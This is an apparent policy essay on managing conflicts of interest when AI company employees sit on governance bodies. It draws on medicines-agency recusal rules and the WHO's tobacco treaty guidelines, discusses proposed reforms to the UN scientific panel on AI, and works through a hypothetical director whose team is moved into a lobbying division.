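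A company employee with rare knowledge can still appear as an "expert witness", who gives evidence and answers questions but takes no part in the committee's discussions or conclusions. Academics face looser rules. If a company funds a professor's work through her university, she can't lead the assessment of that company's medicines, but she can normally remain an ordinary member of the committee.

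According to Tucker and colleagues, the World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports, so critics can object before the experts give their advice. The UN's climate panel keeps its disclosure forms confidential and relies on a standing committee to handle conflicts. Members may be more candid about minor interests in private, but outsiders have to place more trust in the panel, because only the committee can tell whether it has dealt with those interests properly. Tucker and colleagues consider the climate panel's most serious independence problem to be that governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Neither approach to disclosure addresses this.

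Recusal is easier at the medicines agency than it would be on an AI governance board. Each medicine belongs to a particular company, so the agency can identify whom a decision affects, whereas a nonprofit's three-year strategy affects every AI developer a little. An AI governance board would find the agency's separation of evidence from decisions easier to copy than its recusal rules.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested something similar in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, before the UN settled the panel's design. Under their plan, no current employee of a company or government would sit on the main expert committee. Companies would have a separate advisory council, which could add a footnote to the annual report by unanimous agreement. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three with ties to industry. But the plan would have given governments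 more power, because a council of 40 states could have changed the report by a two-thirds vote. The UN instead let company employees join the panel as full members and did not let governments change the report.

### Should governments treat AI developers like tobacco companies?

Health policy has a much stricter model. Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's interests. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. They recommend that officials meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public if possible. They also recommend keeping company employees off any committee that sets health policy and rejecting voluntary codes offered in place of law. The guidelines treat the industry's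 social responsibility programmes as public relations. If governments applied these rules to AI, an executive with King's title could not sit on an official advisory group, whatever her personal record.

Supporters of similar rules for AI can point to the voluntary safety policies that developers offered while legislators were considering binding ones. Exclusion is also simple to apply, because nobody has to judge whether a particular executive is sincere. According to *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022), Article 5.3 has helped persuade people that the tobacco industry has no place in health policy, even where governments have done little to carry it out. Campaigners now cite the article as a precedent for alcohol, fossil fuels and agribusiness.

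But the guidelines rest on two facts about tobacco that don't apply to AI. Cigarettes cause disease and death in ordinary use, so health officials want people to stop using them. Few governments want people to stop using AI, and many want developers to make it safer, which requires talking to the developers. The guidelines also cite a WHO committee that studied the tobacco industry's internal documents and found that the industry had worked for years to subvert health policy. Nobody has published comparable evidence about AI developers. Testing is also different, because a government laboratory can buy and test any cigarette on the market but can't buy an unreleased model.

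The tobacco rules have also been hard to carry out. In *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, Fooks, Smith and colleagues examined 24 of the recommendations and found that 155 countries had implemented an average of 16 percent of them by January 2015. The researchers warn that poor reporting may make this figure too low. New measures typically covered only health ministries, which left companies free to approach finance or trade officials or to work through third parties. Ralston and colleagues found limited evidence on how well the measures work within countries, and note that the measures clash with the usual expectation that officials consult those affected by a policy.

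Full exclusion therefore seems wrong for bodies that gather evidence about AI or bring opponents together. It makes more sense for a body that decides whether a particular company has met a legal duty, because an employee would be judging her own employer or a competitor. Without excluding anyone, governments could also adopt the guidelines' rule against accepting a company's voluntary code in place of a law.

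### Five remedies for the UN panel

In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues proposed five changes to the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel could make three of them itself, but the other two depend on member states and the UN Secretariat.

1. Publish the method for reaching conclusions, including how members choose priorities, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views.
2. Publish a record of how each report develops, with meeting summaries, the evidence people submitted and the replies to expert comments.
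3. Show disagreements, and say how strong the evidence is for each position.
4. Publish every member's interests and every donor's amounts and conditions, and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal and balanced writing teams.
5. Pay for the panel from pooled or ring-fenced funds, and separate its scientific work from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate.

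The third would take little work and would also help readers judge the company employees' influence. If Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind disagreed with a finding on safety tests, readers could see her reasons in a signed note but not in a softened version of the finding. The second could discourage employees from criticising their companies in meetings if the records named speakers, because their managers could read what they said. Summaries could give the arguments without naming members unless they chose to dissent publicly.

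The fourth would do the most to address conflicts of interest, because it gives someone the job of acting on the declarations. The fifth is aimed mainly at governments. A common fund would prevent donors from earmarking money for a particular report, but a large donor could still withdraw.

### A director whose team moves to the lobbying division

Suppose Ruth is head of responsibility at an AI developer and a director of a nonprofit that publishes guidance on AI. Her company moves her team into the division that lobbies governments. She didn't ask for the move, and it doesn't change what she knows about testing models. The European Medicines Agency would have barred her from its committees even before the move, but the nonprofit wants industry directors, so it has to decide what her move changes.

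She should tell the nonprofit as soon as she learns of the transfer. The European Medicines Agency requires committee members to report a planned industry job immediately, even if they have not signed a contract. Its own staff must submit a new declaration straight after an internal transfer, according to its *Handling competing interests*.

The nonprofit should publish her new declaration, which should cover:

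- her new manager's name and duties;
- whether her targets or bonus now depend on policy outcomes;
- her shares in the company;
- the subjects on which her division is lobbying, though not its strategy;
- whether the division must approve what she says in public.

The fourth item matters most in practice, because the chair can use it to work out which parts of a meeting she should miss. If the division is lobbying on a bill about reporting AI accidents, Ruth should leave when the board discusses guidance on accident reporting. She should also leave when the board considers the nonprofit's evidence to legislators, a complaint about her company, or her company's membership and donations. She can stay for discussion of the accounts and the office lease.

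On accident reporting, the board could first question her as a witness, for example about how long an internal investigation takes. She would leave before the discussion, and the minutes would record when she left. She also shouldn't receive the confidential papers for that item. Her colleagues in the lobbying division would find it useful to know what the nonprofit planned to tell legislators, and she shouldn't have to hide it from her own manager.

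The overall strategy is harder, since it touches on almost everything Ruth's company does. The board could vote on it subject by subject, so that she would miss the vote on accident reporting but not the one on AI in schools. Some subjects would affect every developer. On a board with nine company directors and nine from nonprofits, such a subject could require all nine company directors to leave, and the bylaws would need to let the remaining half of the board decide.

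Directors without company ties should review her seat at the next board meeting and again after a year. At the first review, they could keep her on these terms or ask the company to send someone from outside the lobbying division. By the second review, they would have a record of how often she had left the room. If she had missed most of the discussions where they wanted her expertise, her seat would no longer be much use to them. They should also review it immediately if her own job starts to include lobbying.

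### What the rules cost

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude the people who know most. When the European Medicines Agency revised its policy, the drug industry's federation, EFPIA (2024), supported the aim of balancing impartiality with good scientific advice, but warned that strict interpretations could worsen "significant workforce challenges" as research becomes more specialised, according to Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. The federation has an interest in looser rules, but regulators have had the same worry. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes how the FDA used to regularly waive conflicts when it needed an expert's services badly enough.

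The problem may be worse in AI, where much of the experience of building frontier models is inside a few companies. Former employees know a good deal, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a three-year wait would deprive an AI panel of more useful expertise than it would a committee on blood pressure drugs. Letting current employees give evidence but not vote would keep most of their knowledge available. The organisation would still lose the informal help of a colleague who notices a mistake in a draft without being asked.

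Companies could respond to stricter rules by sharing less information. A developer that lost its seat on a board might feel less obliged to cooperate with evaluators such as METR. Laws that require disclosure would reduce this risk.

Money is a more immediate problem for nonprofits. The Partnership on AI couldn't exclude companies without finding new donors for about half its budget. If it capped each donor at 5 percent of its budget, it would need at least 20 donors. It could then withstand losing any one of them, but its staff would spend more time raising money.

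Finally, companies may take their cooperation to forums they control. Fooks and colleagues describe tobacco companies looking for friendlier officials and helping to create new venues for making policy. AI developers already have such a venue in the Frontier Model Forum. Companies lose little by leaving a body with stricter rules if officials treat the Forum's papers as the field's consensus, but they have a reason to stay and accept the rules if officials give more weight to bodies that publish their members' interests and explain how they choose their subjects.
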